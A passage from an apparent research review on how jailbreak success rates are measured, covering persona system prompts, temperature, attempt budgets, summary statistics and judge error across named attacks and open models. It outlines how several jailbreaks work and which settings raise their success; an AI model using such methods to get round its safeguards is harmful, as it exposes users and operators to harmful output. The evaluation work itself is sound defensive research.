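| Llama 2 13B | 14% | 38% | 14% | 18% | 6% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88% | 84% | 76% | 80% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 82% | 86% | 38% | 52% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% | 96% | 90% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 98% | 94% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
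| Mistral 7B | 98% | 100% | 92% | 96% | 98% | 98% |

The conscientious persona, which instructs the model to be cautious and to think about the consequences of its actions, raised Llama 2 7B's rate from 2% to 58%. Without an attack, none of the personas made any model answer a harmful request.

By default and with every persona, the two Llama 2 models have the lowest rates, the two Llama 3 models come next, and the other three have the highest. The order within those groups often changes. By default, Llama 2 7B looks safer than the 13B version by six requests, which could be chance. With the conscientious persona, it looks less safe by 22 requests, which is too large a difference to be chance.

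Park and colleagues then gave these two models 15 role prompts shared online, such as instructions to act as an English tutor or a data analyst. The 7B model had the higher rate with 13 of them, and averaged 52% compared with 25% for the other model. A test with only the default setup would therefore have ranked the models in the opposite order from most of the roles that people might assign.

The reversal is larger with AutoDAN. By default, the attack's success rate is 54% on Llama 3.1 8B and 16% on Llama 2 7B. With the agreeable persona, the rates are 2% and 18%. The gap with the persona is only eight requests, and a few gaps of that size would appear by chance among hundreds of such comparisons. But the fall from 27 successful attacks to one on Llama 3.1 is far too large to explain that way.

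It is less clear how well these results carry over to other requests. On all 520 AdvBench requests, the conscientious persona again raised LAA's rate on Llama 2 7B, from 1.5% to 53.9%. On JailbreakBench and another set, MaliciousInstruct, the rate was 0% with every persona. The judge in those tests, which checks for refusal phrases, can't explain the 0% rates, because the same kind of judge gave rates of 2% and 56% on the 50 AdvBench requests. The difference must come from AdvBench or the way the attack ran on it. The models' ranking still changed on JailbreakBench. Llama 3.1 had the highest rate of the seven models by default, at 90%, but only the fourth highest with the extraverted persona, at 60%.

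### Whether the default setup is special

In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one persona gave a higher rate than the default. Park and colleagues suggest that safety training may work best under the conditions used during training. But if the default were one of six interchangeable setups, it would have the highest rate only one time in six, so at least one persona would have a higher rate in about 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations. The count is therefore evidence that the default is a poor guide to the worst case, but not that it is unusually safe.

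Tuning the attack prompts under the default setup might have hidden such an advantage. This probably made little difference for LAA. When the team tuned LAA with a persona in place, about 80% of the suffixes were identical, and the success rates changed by at most 12 points.

The wording of a persona affects the rate, as does its meaning. Park and colleagues tested ten paraphrases of each persona on Llama 2 13B. The five traits stayed in the same order, from openness with the highest average rate to agreeableness with the lowest, but each average was 6 to 17 points higher than the rate for the original prompt. The original agreeable persona lowered the rate from 14% to 6%, while its paraphrases raised it to 18.4% on average, so testing only the original wording would have led to the wrong conclusion about that persona.

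The team also looked for these effects in the activations of Llama 2 13B. They recorded the activations just before the model began to respond and trained a simple classifier on them to predict whether the attack would succeed. Given one success and one failure, the classifier gave the success the higher score about 97% of the time. It did so 89% of the time when trained on the personas and applied to the role prompts. Much of the difference between successes and failures is therefore already present before the first word of the response, which fits the idea that refusals depend on the whole preceding text. The experiment doesn't show that these activations cause the refusals.

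To summarise how much a model's rate depends on its system prompt, Park and colleagues propose an indicator:

SSI = 1 − 2 · SD(ASR)

where SD is the standard deviation across the setups. Despite the shared abbreviation, this is not Larsen's stability index, but it has the same limitation. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have nearly equal default rates under LAA, and the indicator separates them clearly, at 0.88 and 0.62. But Vicuna has the best score of all, 0.98, because the attack nearly always works.

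### How temperature changes the effect of a system prompt

Greedy decoding also affects these comparisons. Park and colleagues repeated the persona tests on Llama 2 7B at several temperatures. With LAA, the differences between setups were largest at temperature 0 and shrank as the temperature rose. The rate for the default setup rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1, which the original LAA tests used. The jump from 2% to 58% is therefore partly due to greedy decoding.

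AutoDAN showed the opposite pattern, with similar rates for all setups at temperature 0 and larger differences at higher temperatures. PAIR showed no clear trend, though its rates were too low to reveal much. Testing only at temperature 0 would therefore exaggerate the system prompt's importance for one attack and understate it for another. Varying temperature and system prompt one at a time would miss this, so testers have to try combinations of the two.

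### Who controls each setting

Whether a high rate under some system prompt is a security problem depends on whether an attacker can put that prompt in place.

| Setting | Open model on the attacker's computer | Developer account (API) | Consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Attacker | Usually the provider | Provider |
| System prompt | Attacker | Account holder | Operator |
| Temperature | Attacker | Often the account holder | Operator |
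| Attack prompt | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker |
| Number of attempts | Attacker | Attacker, within the provider's limits | Attacker, within the provider's limits |

In 2024, Jiang and colleagues found that removing the chat template from GPT-3.5 raised the attack success rate from 6.3% to 76.9%. They could not run the same test on Gemini or Claude, because those interfaces did not let users change the template. Such a weakness matters a great deal for a model with public weights, but much less for one behind an interface that always applies the template. API access falls in between, because an attacker can open an account and write the system prompt.

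When the attacker controls a setting, the relevant attack success rate is the highest that any available choice produces. For LAA, that rate is at least 86% on Llama 2 7B, reached with a creative-writing role, and at least 64% on the 13B model. The worst case may be higher, since an attacker could choose a different system prompt for each request. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of system prompts tried, much as the any-of-k rate rises with k, so a fair comparison needs the same system prompts for every model.

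An operator who controls the system prompt only needs to know how the product behaves with the prompt it will use. An average over a hundred other prompts helps little with that, as does a published ranking based on the default prompt. Testing every prompt in full would be expensive for a company with many products, but a short test may be enough to find the worst ones. Helm and colleagues predicted which of their 100 Gemma setups were in the most vulnerable quarter. They used a few test results from each setup and the similarity of its responses to those of setups they had already tested. On a scale where guessing would score about 0.25 and a perfect ranking 1, the predictions scored 0.73 with ten test prompts and 0.86 with fifty.

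## Re-tests of published rankings of attack methods

In 2023, Huang, Gupta and colleagues reported that they could make a model answer harmful requests just by changing its decoding settings, without a jailbreak prompt. In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, they gave this attack, Generation Exploitation, a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two figures measure different things, so the 58-point lead depends on the details of the test.

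For GCG, Huang and colleagues ran 500 optimization steps per request and drew one response to the final prompt. For their own attack, they drew eight responses under each of 49 decoding settings, and a scoring model picked the most harmful-looking of the 392. A separate model then judged that response. Their attack's 89% success rate is therefore close to the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses was harmful, while GCG's 31% is based on a single response per request.

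A fairer test would judge responses to 392 of the 500 prompts that GCG produced during its run. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest this but did not run GCG themselves, so their re-test removes the evidence for the published ranking without showing that the reverse is true. GCG would probably have gained a lot from the extra tries. In Beyer and colleagues' experiments, its success rate on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 37% with one response to 79% with fifty.

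### What the decoding settings did

Huang and colleagues varied the settings and the number of responses together. Chouldechova and colleagues separated the two by drawing 49 responses per request under every setting. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2, since the original test stopped at 1.

On Llama 2 13B, raising the temperature increased the any-of-49 rate but mostly left the one-response rate near 20%, as in this made-up example:

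| | Chance of success per response | One-response rate | Any-of-49 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 100% for 20 requests, 0% for 80 | 20% | 20% |
| High temperature | 80% for 20 requests, 5% for 80 | 20% | 93.5% |

The estimates for individual requests shifted in the same way, though less consistently. The one-response rate stayed steady, which partly contradicts Huang and colleagues' claim that some decoding settings make a model more vulnerable even to a single try. This doesn't refute the claim for every model, since the one-response rate rose more clearly with temperature on Llama 2 7B.

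One of the re-test's 49 settings keeps only the most probable token, so all 49 responses to a request under that setting should have been identical. Some differed anyway, possibly because the software had split the model across several GPUs and stored its numbers at low precision.

### A baseline with only one try

Attack papers often include a baseline, the success rate of the unaltered requests, to show how much the attack adds. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024), Chu, Liu and colleagues compared 17 attack methods on eight models. They allowed the attacks about fifty tries per request but sent each unaltered request only once.

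Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 requests from that paper to Llama 2 7B fifty times, unaltered, at temperature 2. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. The best of the 17 attacks, LAA, had a published success rate of 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%. Taken at face value, these rates would place repeating an unaltered request fifty times above most of the attacks.

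The comparison is imperfect, partly because Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge. They expect the two judges to agree on most responses but warn against comparing the figures directly. Temperature 2 also produces a lot of nonsense. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of responses, independently of one another, then sampling fifty responses per request would count about 64% of requests as successes even if every attack had failed.

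Many of the 160 requests aren't harmful either, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. That helps explain why Llama 2 7B had a published baseline of 31% with a single response. The attacks were tested on the same requests, so their rates are inflated too. Still, the 83% shows that readers can't use a one-try baseline to work out how much of an attack's success comes from the attack.

### Two attacks with new budgets

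Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna 7B by changing the attacks' budgets. One, DeepInception, places the request inside a story within a story. The other, which they call rewriting, has the target model rephrase the request over several rounds.

| Test | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% (one response) | 64% (five searches of up to five rounds) |
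| New | 66% (five responses) | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) |

Rewriting went from leading DeepInception by 32 points to trailing it by 50. Nguyen and colleagues used only 50 requests, did not repeat the runs and do not claim statistical significance, but the gaps are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. Even if each attack had received its own random set of requests, the 95% intervals would be about 13 to 51 points for rewriting's lead and 33 to 67 points for DeepInception's.

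The number of responses is only part of the explanation. It accounts for DeepInception's rise, because the attack prompt stayed the same and the model answered it five times. Rewriting, however, lost four of its five searches as well as most of its responses. Each revision builds on the one before, so a single search that starts badly cannot start over. If one search succeeds on 16% of requests, five independent ones could succeed on up to 58%, which is close to the 64% in the original test. The loss of the other searches could therefore explain most of the drop. Five searches of one round each would also have used five responses, and might have given a very different rate.

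In the original test, the judge scored only the last revision from each search. If the new test kept that rule, the judge scored one response per request for rewriting and five for DeepInception. Rewriting also calls the target model to rephrase prompts and check for refusals, so methods that produce the same number of answers may not use the same amount of computation.

### Eleven attacks with the same budget

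*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) re-tested published attacks more broadly. It gave each attack the same budget of target-model responses, counting refusals and any responses the attack used to warm up, and recorded the success rate at every budget up to 100 responses.

In a test of 200 HarmBench requests on Llama 3.1 8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests after five responses, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. After 100 responses, TAP had succeeded on 91.5% and Best-of-N on 96.0%. TAP's early lead is well beyond chance, with an interval of about 7 to 27 points. Best-of-N's later lead is only nine requests, and its interval just includes zero, so it is safer to conclude that TAP's advantage disappeared than that Best-of-N overtook it.

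The next table averages the rates for eight of the attacks over five target models (two versions of Llama 3.1, two of OpenAI's gpt-oss, and GPT-4o), using the 100 JailbreakBench requests:

| Attack method | 1 response | 5 responses | 30 responses | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
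| AutoDAN-Turbo | 6.8% | 26.6% | 44.6% | 60.6% |
| GPTFuzzer | 5.6% | 17.4% | 30.2% | 39.8% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| AutoDAN | 2.0% | 10.0% | 33.8% | 44.2% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

ReNeLLM, which has a language model rewrite the request and then hides it in a structured task, ranks first at every budget. The order of the other attacks changes a lot, with PAIR last after one response, third after five and sixth after 100. Seven of the 28 pairs of attacks switch order between one response and 100. Some of the differences after one response are tiny, though. PAIR had four successes in 500 (0.8%) and AutoDAN had ten (2.0%).

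The target models ran at temperature 0 throughout, so these reversals come from the new prompts each attack tries, and greedy decoding does not prevent them.

The ranking also varies across the five models in the average. Best-of-N leads TAP on average after 100 responses mainly because of the gpt-oss models, where it leads 79% to 56% on the smaller model and 74% to 31% on the larger. TAP leads 87% to 57% on GPT-4o, so a different choice of target models could have put TAP ahead on average.

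The ranking also depends on which model writes the attack prompts. The table's results use Qwen 2.5 7B. When He and colleagues used Mistral 7B instead, Rainbow Teaming's rate after 100 responses fell from 77.2% to 66.4% and AutoDAN-Turbo's rose from 60.6% to 67.0%, so Rainbow Teaming dropped from third place to fifth.

To check the stability of the curves, He and colleagues resampled the requests 2,000 times for two of the target models. The general shapes held, but the intervals for some attacks overlapped, and resampling requests doesn't measure how much the results would vary if the attacks were run again. Two of their tables may incidentally show some of that variation. Best-of-N doesn't need a second model to write its prompts, and the paper describes its results as unchanged when that model changes. Yet its average rate on HarmBench is 81.3% in one table and 78.4% in the other, and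 its rates on the smaller gpt-oss model are 92.0% and 85.5%, respectively. If these are separate runs, repeating the attack moved one rate by 6.5 points, more than the 1.4 points between Best-of-N and Rainbow Teaming after 100 responses in the table above.

### Best, mean and union

Most attacks have settings of their own, such as the template for the attack prompt or the number of rounds. Papers usually report the combination that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two more figures. Their Variant Sensitivity Measure shows how far the best configuration is above the average one:

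VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

It is 0 if all configurations do equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union coverage is the share of requests for which at least one configuration succeeds:

UC = (number of requests that succeed under any configuration) / (number of requests)

They tested PAIR on Mistral 7B with 100 HarmBench requests, combining three templates with one, two or three rounds. The best of the nine configurations succeeded on 69% of requests and the mean was 39.7%, so VSM is (69 − 39.7)/69, or 0.425. The three templates with three rounds each succeeded on 88% between them. They also tested bijection learning, which teaches the model a made-up alphabet and then sends the request in it:

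| Attack on Mistral 7B | Configurations | Best | Mean | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| Bijection learning | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |

Bijection learning ranks above PAIR when judged by its best configuration or by the union, but below PAIR when judged by the mean. The tester can therefore reverse the ranking just by summarising the same results differently.

The mean is the least reliable of these figures because it depends on which configurations the tester includes. Adding settings that never work lowers the mean without making the attack weaker. For PAIR, the mean includes versions with only one or two rounds, which are closer to the same attack with a smaller budget than to different attacks. With only the three-round versions, the mean is 59% and VSM drops to 0.145.

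The best configuration in bijection learning's grid, which produced the 81%, leaves all 26 letters of the alphabet unchanged, so it doesn't encode the request at all. The six configurations that leave every letter unchanged average 65.7%, and most of the other 30 are at or near zero. Bijection learning would also have a higher mean than PAIR if only those six were counted.

The union has the opposite problem, since it can only grow as the tester adds configurations. Bijection learning had 36 chances per request. Maple and colleagues conclude that different templates succeed on different requests, because PAIR rose from 69% with its best template to 88% with all three. They may be right, but using three templates also means running the attack three times. Running the best template three times could have reached anything from 69% to 97%, depending on how its chance of success varies across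 requests. Without that control, the effect of using different templates can't be separated from the effect of repeating the attack.

The best rate has a smaller bias. A tester who picks the best of 36 configurations and reports its rate on the same requests will tend to pick one that did well partly by luck, so the reported rate will tend to be too high. Choosing the configuration on some requests and reporting its rate on others avoids this bias.

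Each of the three figures can be useful if it matches the attacker being considered. The best rate applies to an attacker who already knows which configuration to use, and the union applies to one who tries them all. The mean applies to one who picks at random from the tester's list, which few attackers would do.

### Thirty attacks at their original settings

If published rates were mostly luck, they should change when someone reruns the same attack under the same conditions. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Jailbreak Foundry*. They used AI agents to rebuild 30 attacks from the papers describing them, with the original code where it existed. They then ran each attack on the same target model and request set as one published result, and kept the original judge where practical.

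On average, the new rates were 0.26 points higher than the published ones. They typically differed by 5.7 points in either direction, and the differences ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher. So most of the published rates were fairly close to the new ones.

The average is near zero partly because of the method. When an attack fell more than ten points short, the team sent an agent back to look for mistakes in the code, but did not do so for attacks that came out too high. For the six attacks with the largest initial gaps, this review cut the average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6.

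Seven of the attacks allow a small check on rankings because they all used AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as both target model and judge. The published and re-tested success rates put 19 of the 21 pairs in the same order. PAIR led ReNeLLM by 62% to 59% in the papers but trailed by 64% to 72% in the re-test. The order also reversed for two newer attacks, as SCP fell from 92% to 80% and QueryAttack rose from 82% to 84%.

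A success rate can reproduce well and still be useless for comparing attacks. Repeating Generation Exploitation with all 392 responses might well give about 89% again, but that wouldn't show whether it beats GCG. Fang and colleagues kept each attack's original budget in this test, so they checked whether the rates reproduce but not whether it is fair to compare them.

They also found that rebuilding an attack without its original code can make it look much weaker than it is. For five attacks, they compared versions built from the paper alone with versions that also drew on the code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, and one attack's rate rose by 48.6 points. Anyone who gets a low rate when re-testing a published attack has to rule out this explanation. He and colleagues took most of their attacks from a shared library, and Nguyen and colleagues adapted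 theirs to the models and hardware they had, so some of the low rates in both studies may be due to the implementation.

### An order that held

The most direct evidence for stable rankings comes from *The Great Pretender*, by Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026). They ran Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo (an attack that leads up to the request over several turns) against five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two versions of the safety classifier Llama Guard as judges. They varied the seed, the temperatures of the target model and the judge, and how many times in a row the judge had to classify a result as harmful before it counted.

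Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered attack success rates by 12 to 24 points, with PAIR falling from 96% to 80%. Changing the target model's temperature shifted the rates by up to 18 points in no consistent direction. Changing the attack seed usually shifted them by at most 20 points, but by up to 50 for Best-of-N with the larger judge. Monteuuis and colleagues nonetheless report that PAIR stayed ahead of TAP, and TAP ahead of Best-of-N, under the stricter success rule. They also report that changing the temperature or seed did not change the order, and conclude that papers can rank attacks without reporting either.

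That is a strong conclusion to draw from a very small test. The results section describes ten requests, but an appendix bases the confidence intervals on 1,000 requests and five seeds, or 5,000 runs, even though the requests are supposed to be a subset of JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful ones. The rates in the text are all multiples of 2%, as they would be with ten requests and five seeds. If there were really 50 runs, the intervals should be about ten times as wide as the appendix implies. Even those wider intervals would be too narrow for a claim about new requests, since five runs on one request aren't five independent requests. A test this small can show that PAIR is far ahead of Best-of-N on those ten requests, but it would easily miss a reversal between two attacks that are close.

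The strict success rule also answers a different question from the one that matters to most attackers. If each of k attempts on request i succeeds independently with probability p_i, the share of requests that succeed every time is

(1/R) Σ_i p_i^k

The share of requests on which an attack succeeds in all k attempts falls as k grows, while the share on which it succeeds at least once rises. Suppose one attack always works on 30% of requests and never on the rest, and another works half the time on every request. Over ten attempts, the first attack scores 30% under either rule. The second succeeds at least once on 99.9% of requests but succeeds every time on only 0.1%. A ranking that holds under a stricter rule may still reverse when attackers get more tries.

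The ten evaluations also probably did not test the attacks' reliability. With the judge at temperature 0, the rate was exactly the same after ten evaluations as after one, which is what would happen if the judge scored one stored response ten times. New responses from the target model would almost certainly have produced some disagreement between the scores. The strict rule therefore seems to measure how consistently the judge scores the same response.

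The paper is also inconsistent about the effect of the judge's temperature. Its list of contributions says raising the temperature from 0 to 1 "inflates" the success rate from a single evaluation by up to 54 points. The results section instead reports a fall of 15 to 54 points, with Crescendo dropping from 86% to 32% when the rule required ten harmful verdicts. The fall makes more sense, because a judge whose verdicts vary will rarely give the same one ten times in a row. How the judge's temperature affects a single verdict remains unclear.

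Monteuuis and colleagues also applied the strict rule during the attack, so that the search kept only prompts that passed ten times in a row. This raised the final rate under the ten-verdict rule by 12 to 30 points. Two papers could report Best-of-N rates that differ by that much because one filtered its prompts more strictly.

Repeated runs are also worth recording because a model's responses can vary even at temperature 0. In a side experiment, two commercial models each received 20 harmless prompts ten times at that setting. The responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

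Even if the order in *The Great Pretender* is stable within that experiment, it doesn't hold in *Fair ASR*, where PAIR's average success rate is below TAP's at every budget listed. On Llama 3.1 8B, a target model in both studies, *Fair ASR* reports HarmBench success rates after 100 responses of 96.0% for Best-of-N, 91.5% for TAP and 79.5% for PAIR, the reverse of the order in *The Great Pretender*.

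## Errors and randomness in the judges

Judges sometimes flag a harmless response as harmful. These false positives matter more as the number of responses grows, because a single one makes a request count as broken. If a judge flags a share f of harmless responses and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false positive among k harmless responses has the same form as the formula for repeated attempts:

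1 − (1 − f)^k

| Share of harmless responses flagged | 1 response | 10 responses | 50 responses | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99% | 100% |

Suppose two models always refuse every request. The judge wrongly flags 1% of the first model's refusals and 0.5% of the second's, perhaps because the first model often repeats the request before refusing. With one response per request, the models look almost identical. With 100 responses per request, if one flagged response counts as a jailbreak, their measured attack success rates are 63% and 39%, although they are equally safe.

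If the judge made mistakes equally often on both models' responses, this gap would not appear, and real gaps would shrink. If the judge also caught every harmful response, the measured gap would be the true gap multiplied by (1 − f)^k. With f at 1% and k at 100 responses, a true gap of 20 points would be measured as about 7.

Measured error rates can be much higher than 1%. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four widely used safety judges on 100 human-labelled responses, half of them harmful. The judges flagged 10% to 22% of the harmless responses as harmful. If those rates applied to every response, nearly all requests would count as broken after 50 tries.

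In real tests, a judge can produce far fewer false positives than its error rate on the sets used to test judges would suggest. When Beyer and colleagues sampled 1,000 responses to each plain request from the model with circuit breakers, the StrongREJECT judge flagged at least one response for only 9% of requests at temperature 0.7 and 13% at temperature 1. Even if all those flags were wrong, an error rate of about one in 7,000 responses, spread evenly over the requests, would explain the 13%. The difference is probably because plain refusals are easy to recognise, while the sets used to test judges contain harder cases. False positives should therefore build up fastest when a model produces a lot of borderline or garbled text.

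### Two error rates in one formula

Judges also miss harmful responses. Let α be the true success rate, TPR (the true-positive rate) the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and FPR (the false-positive rate) the share of harmless ones that it flags. With one response per request, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the rate a tester should expect to measure is

expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

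In their example, two systems each give a harmful response half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's responses correctly. Yet it is expected to flag 46% of the first system's responses as harmful and 60% of the second's. These figures imply that the judge is more lenient with the first system, flagging 76% of its harmful responses and 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

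Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar case with real models, reported by the team that created the LAA attack. Both of the team's judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same team's results, the ranking of two other models depended on the judge. A rule-based judge gave the attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

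Under the formula, judge errors can't reverse a one-response ranking if the error rates are the same for both models and the judge flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones. They do shrink the gap between the models' measured success rates. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on attacks that unfold over long conversations, compared its judge with human labels on 279 samples. The judge flagged 15 of 157 harmless samples and missed 18 of 122 harmful ones. With those error rates, a true success rate of 5% would appear as 13%, and one of 90% as 78%. The two kinds of error would cancel only at a true rate of about 39%.

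A tester who knows the error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

estimated α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of a task, uses an equivalent correction but treats the result only as a check on its main figures. That caution makes sense for well-protected models, because the correction is least reliable when rates are low. The *ATTCK-R* figures would correct a measured rate of 13.3% to 5%, but with only 157 harmless samples, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 6% to 15%. The corrected rate would be about 9% if the false-positive rate were 6%, and zero if it were 15%.

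Some judges are much less accurate. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the best panel of judges missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The panel would flag about 38% of responses from a system that never gave a hazardous one, if those responses were as hard to judge as the ones used to test the panel. The benchmark compares each system with a fixed reference so that some of the error cancels out, but according to its documentation, errors may vary between systems and attacks.

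### Eight attacks and three judges

Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges on eight attacks. The first only looks for refusal phrases. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers. The third is Qwen3-30B, a language model that follows the StrongREJECT instructions. It gives a refusal a score of zero and scores any other answer by how specific and convincing it is. These are the average success rates on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3-8B, with 50 requests per model:

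| Attack method | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Example dialogues | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

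The translation attack sends the request in languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic and translates the answer back into English. It ranks first with two judges and last with the third. The team found that 31 of the 50 Vicuna responses that the classifier's selection step picked for this attack only translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help with the request.

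The other attacks also change rank. Between the first column and the last, 20 of the 28 pairs of attacks switch order, so the two rankings are closer to reversed than to identical. The three attacks that rank highest under the phrase judge all gave it several responses per request, which is consistent with the idea that its mistakes accumulate over responses. But persuasion also gave it five responses per request and ranked seventh.

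The last column isn't necessarily correct, because Nguyen and colleagues did not check Qwen3 against human labels. Qwen3-30B also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack and then, as a judge, ranked that attack first. For DeepInception, which asks for a story, the classifier counted no successes in 150 cases and Qwen3 counted 56. The classifier may be poor at recognising harm in fiction. Eiras and colleagues found this weakness in a different judge, from HarmBench. When they had a language model retell responses as stories, the share of harmful responses that this judge missed rose from 12% to 36%, though people gave the stories the same labels as the originals.

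The three target models, by contrast, kept the same order with every judge. Llama 2 was the safest on average, followed by Qwen3-8B and then Vicuna, although with the classifier only three points separated Llama 2 and Qwen3-8B.

### One hundred tries at a plain request

Nguyen and colleagues also sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 100 times, with no attack and at temperature 0.8. In the main test, which used one response per request, the success rate was 0% under all three judges.

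| Judge | Requests with at least one success in 100 |
|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 100% |
| Classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3 with StrongREJECT instructions | 50% |
| Informal manual review | About 42% |

The phrase judge's result could go from 0% to 100% even if the judge rarely made mistakes. Suppose one response in 25 contains none of the listed phrases, whether or not it is harmful. There would then be a 13% chance that 50 single responses all contained a listed phrase, but with 100 tries per request, 98% of requests would get at least one response without any. Some of the responses that passed were incoherent text containing a few words from the request.

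The manual figure is uncertain because one author reviewed the responses without written criteria, and with only 50 requests, the 95% interval around 42% runs from about 29% to 56%. The figure agrees fairly well with the Qwen3 judge's, and the paper reports that the two also mostly agreed on individual cases. If both are roughly right, Llama 2 gives a harmful answer to many requests that it refuses on the first try, but the phrase judge more than doubles their number.

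### What people found in flagged responses

The largest human check, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), ran five attacks, including plain repeated sampling, on four open models with 100 HarmBench requests. People then labelled 6,642 responses that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, and considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the other way round, but it also says that the least harmful rating was the most common.) The threshold for harmful was not especially high, since instructions that would not work and partial answers with warnings both counted.

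This 22% is the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. Beyer and colleagues found 54% to 59% for the same judge. The two studies covered different attacks and chose responses differently, which probably explains much of the gap. Neither figure is the judge's false-positive rate, which would also require a count of the harmless responses it passed.

The paper's title refers to a second result, in which four other judges scored 2,746 of the labelled responses, half harmful and half harmless. Their average accuracy was barely better than guessing (57% in one part of the paper and 53% in another). But StrongREJECT had already flagged every response in this set, so it lacked the ordinary refusals that make up most of a real test. The judges would have scored much higher with those included. The result still matters for any-of-k rates, because a few difficult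 responses can decide whether a request counts as broken.

The judge's precision also differed enough between attacks to change their ranking. In the paper's main example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after the team multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision on that attack. An attack that tries thousands of prompts and stops at the first flagged response gives the judge many chances to make a mistake, and a single false positive counts as a success.

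Multiplying by the judge's precision is a reasonable correction when each broken request has one flagged response, but it overcorrects when there are several. If 22% of flagged responses are really harmful and the judge's mistakes are independent, a request with five flagged responses has about a 70% chance of including a harmful one. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

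Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% when the other three were all wrong. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%, but some of that gain is probably luck, because the team picked those requests using the same verdicts it used to measure accuracy.

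### Grading the same response again

A language model used as a judge can also give different verdicts on the same input. Tamba (2026) studied this in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, using aisev, an open-source safety-testing program from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program didn't set a temperature or seed for its judge, so the judge ran at the provider's default temperature of 1. Over 20 identical runs, the verdicts on some items were split almost evenly between pass and fail.

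Setting the temperature to 0 made the verdicts steadier, but the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed between runs, even when Tamba also forced the judge to take the most probable token each time. Tamba made 690 calls to models from two providers. Because the study used only items close to the pass mark, it can't show how often ordinary verdicts change. Testers who use Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 as the judge can't set the temperature to 0, because those models no longer have a temperature setting.

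In *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), judges chose the safer of two responses, and some votes changed between runs at temperature 0, partly because of the software that runs the models. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that such small disturbances can change a vote only when the judge finds the two responses about equally safe. They recommend repeating the runs and averaging the results.

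Randomness in the judge has a limited effect on success rates measured with one response per request. If 10 of 100 requests have a borderline response that the judge flags half the time, regrading changes the total by about 1.6 points (one standard deviation). That could swap two models that are a point or two apart. The effect is larger for any-of-k rates, since a request with five borderline responses would get at least one harmful verdict 97% of the time. Under a rule that requires every verdict to be harmful, randomness instead lowers the success rate, as it did in *The Great Pretender* with a judge at temperature 1.

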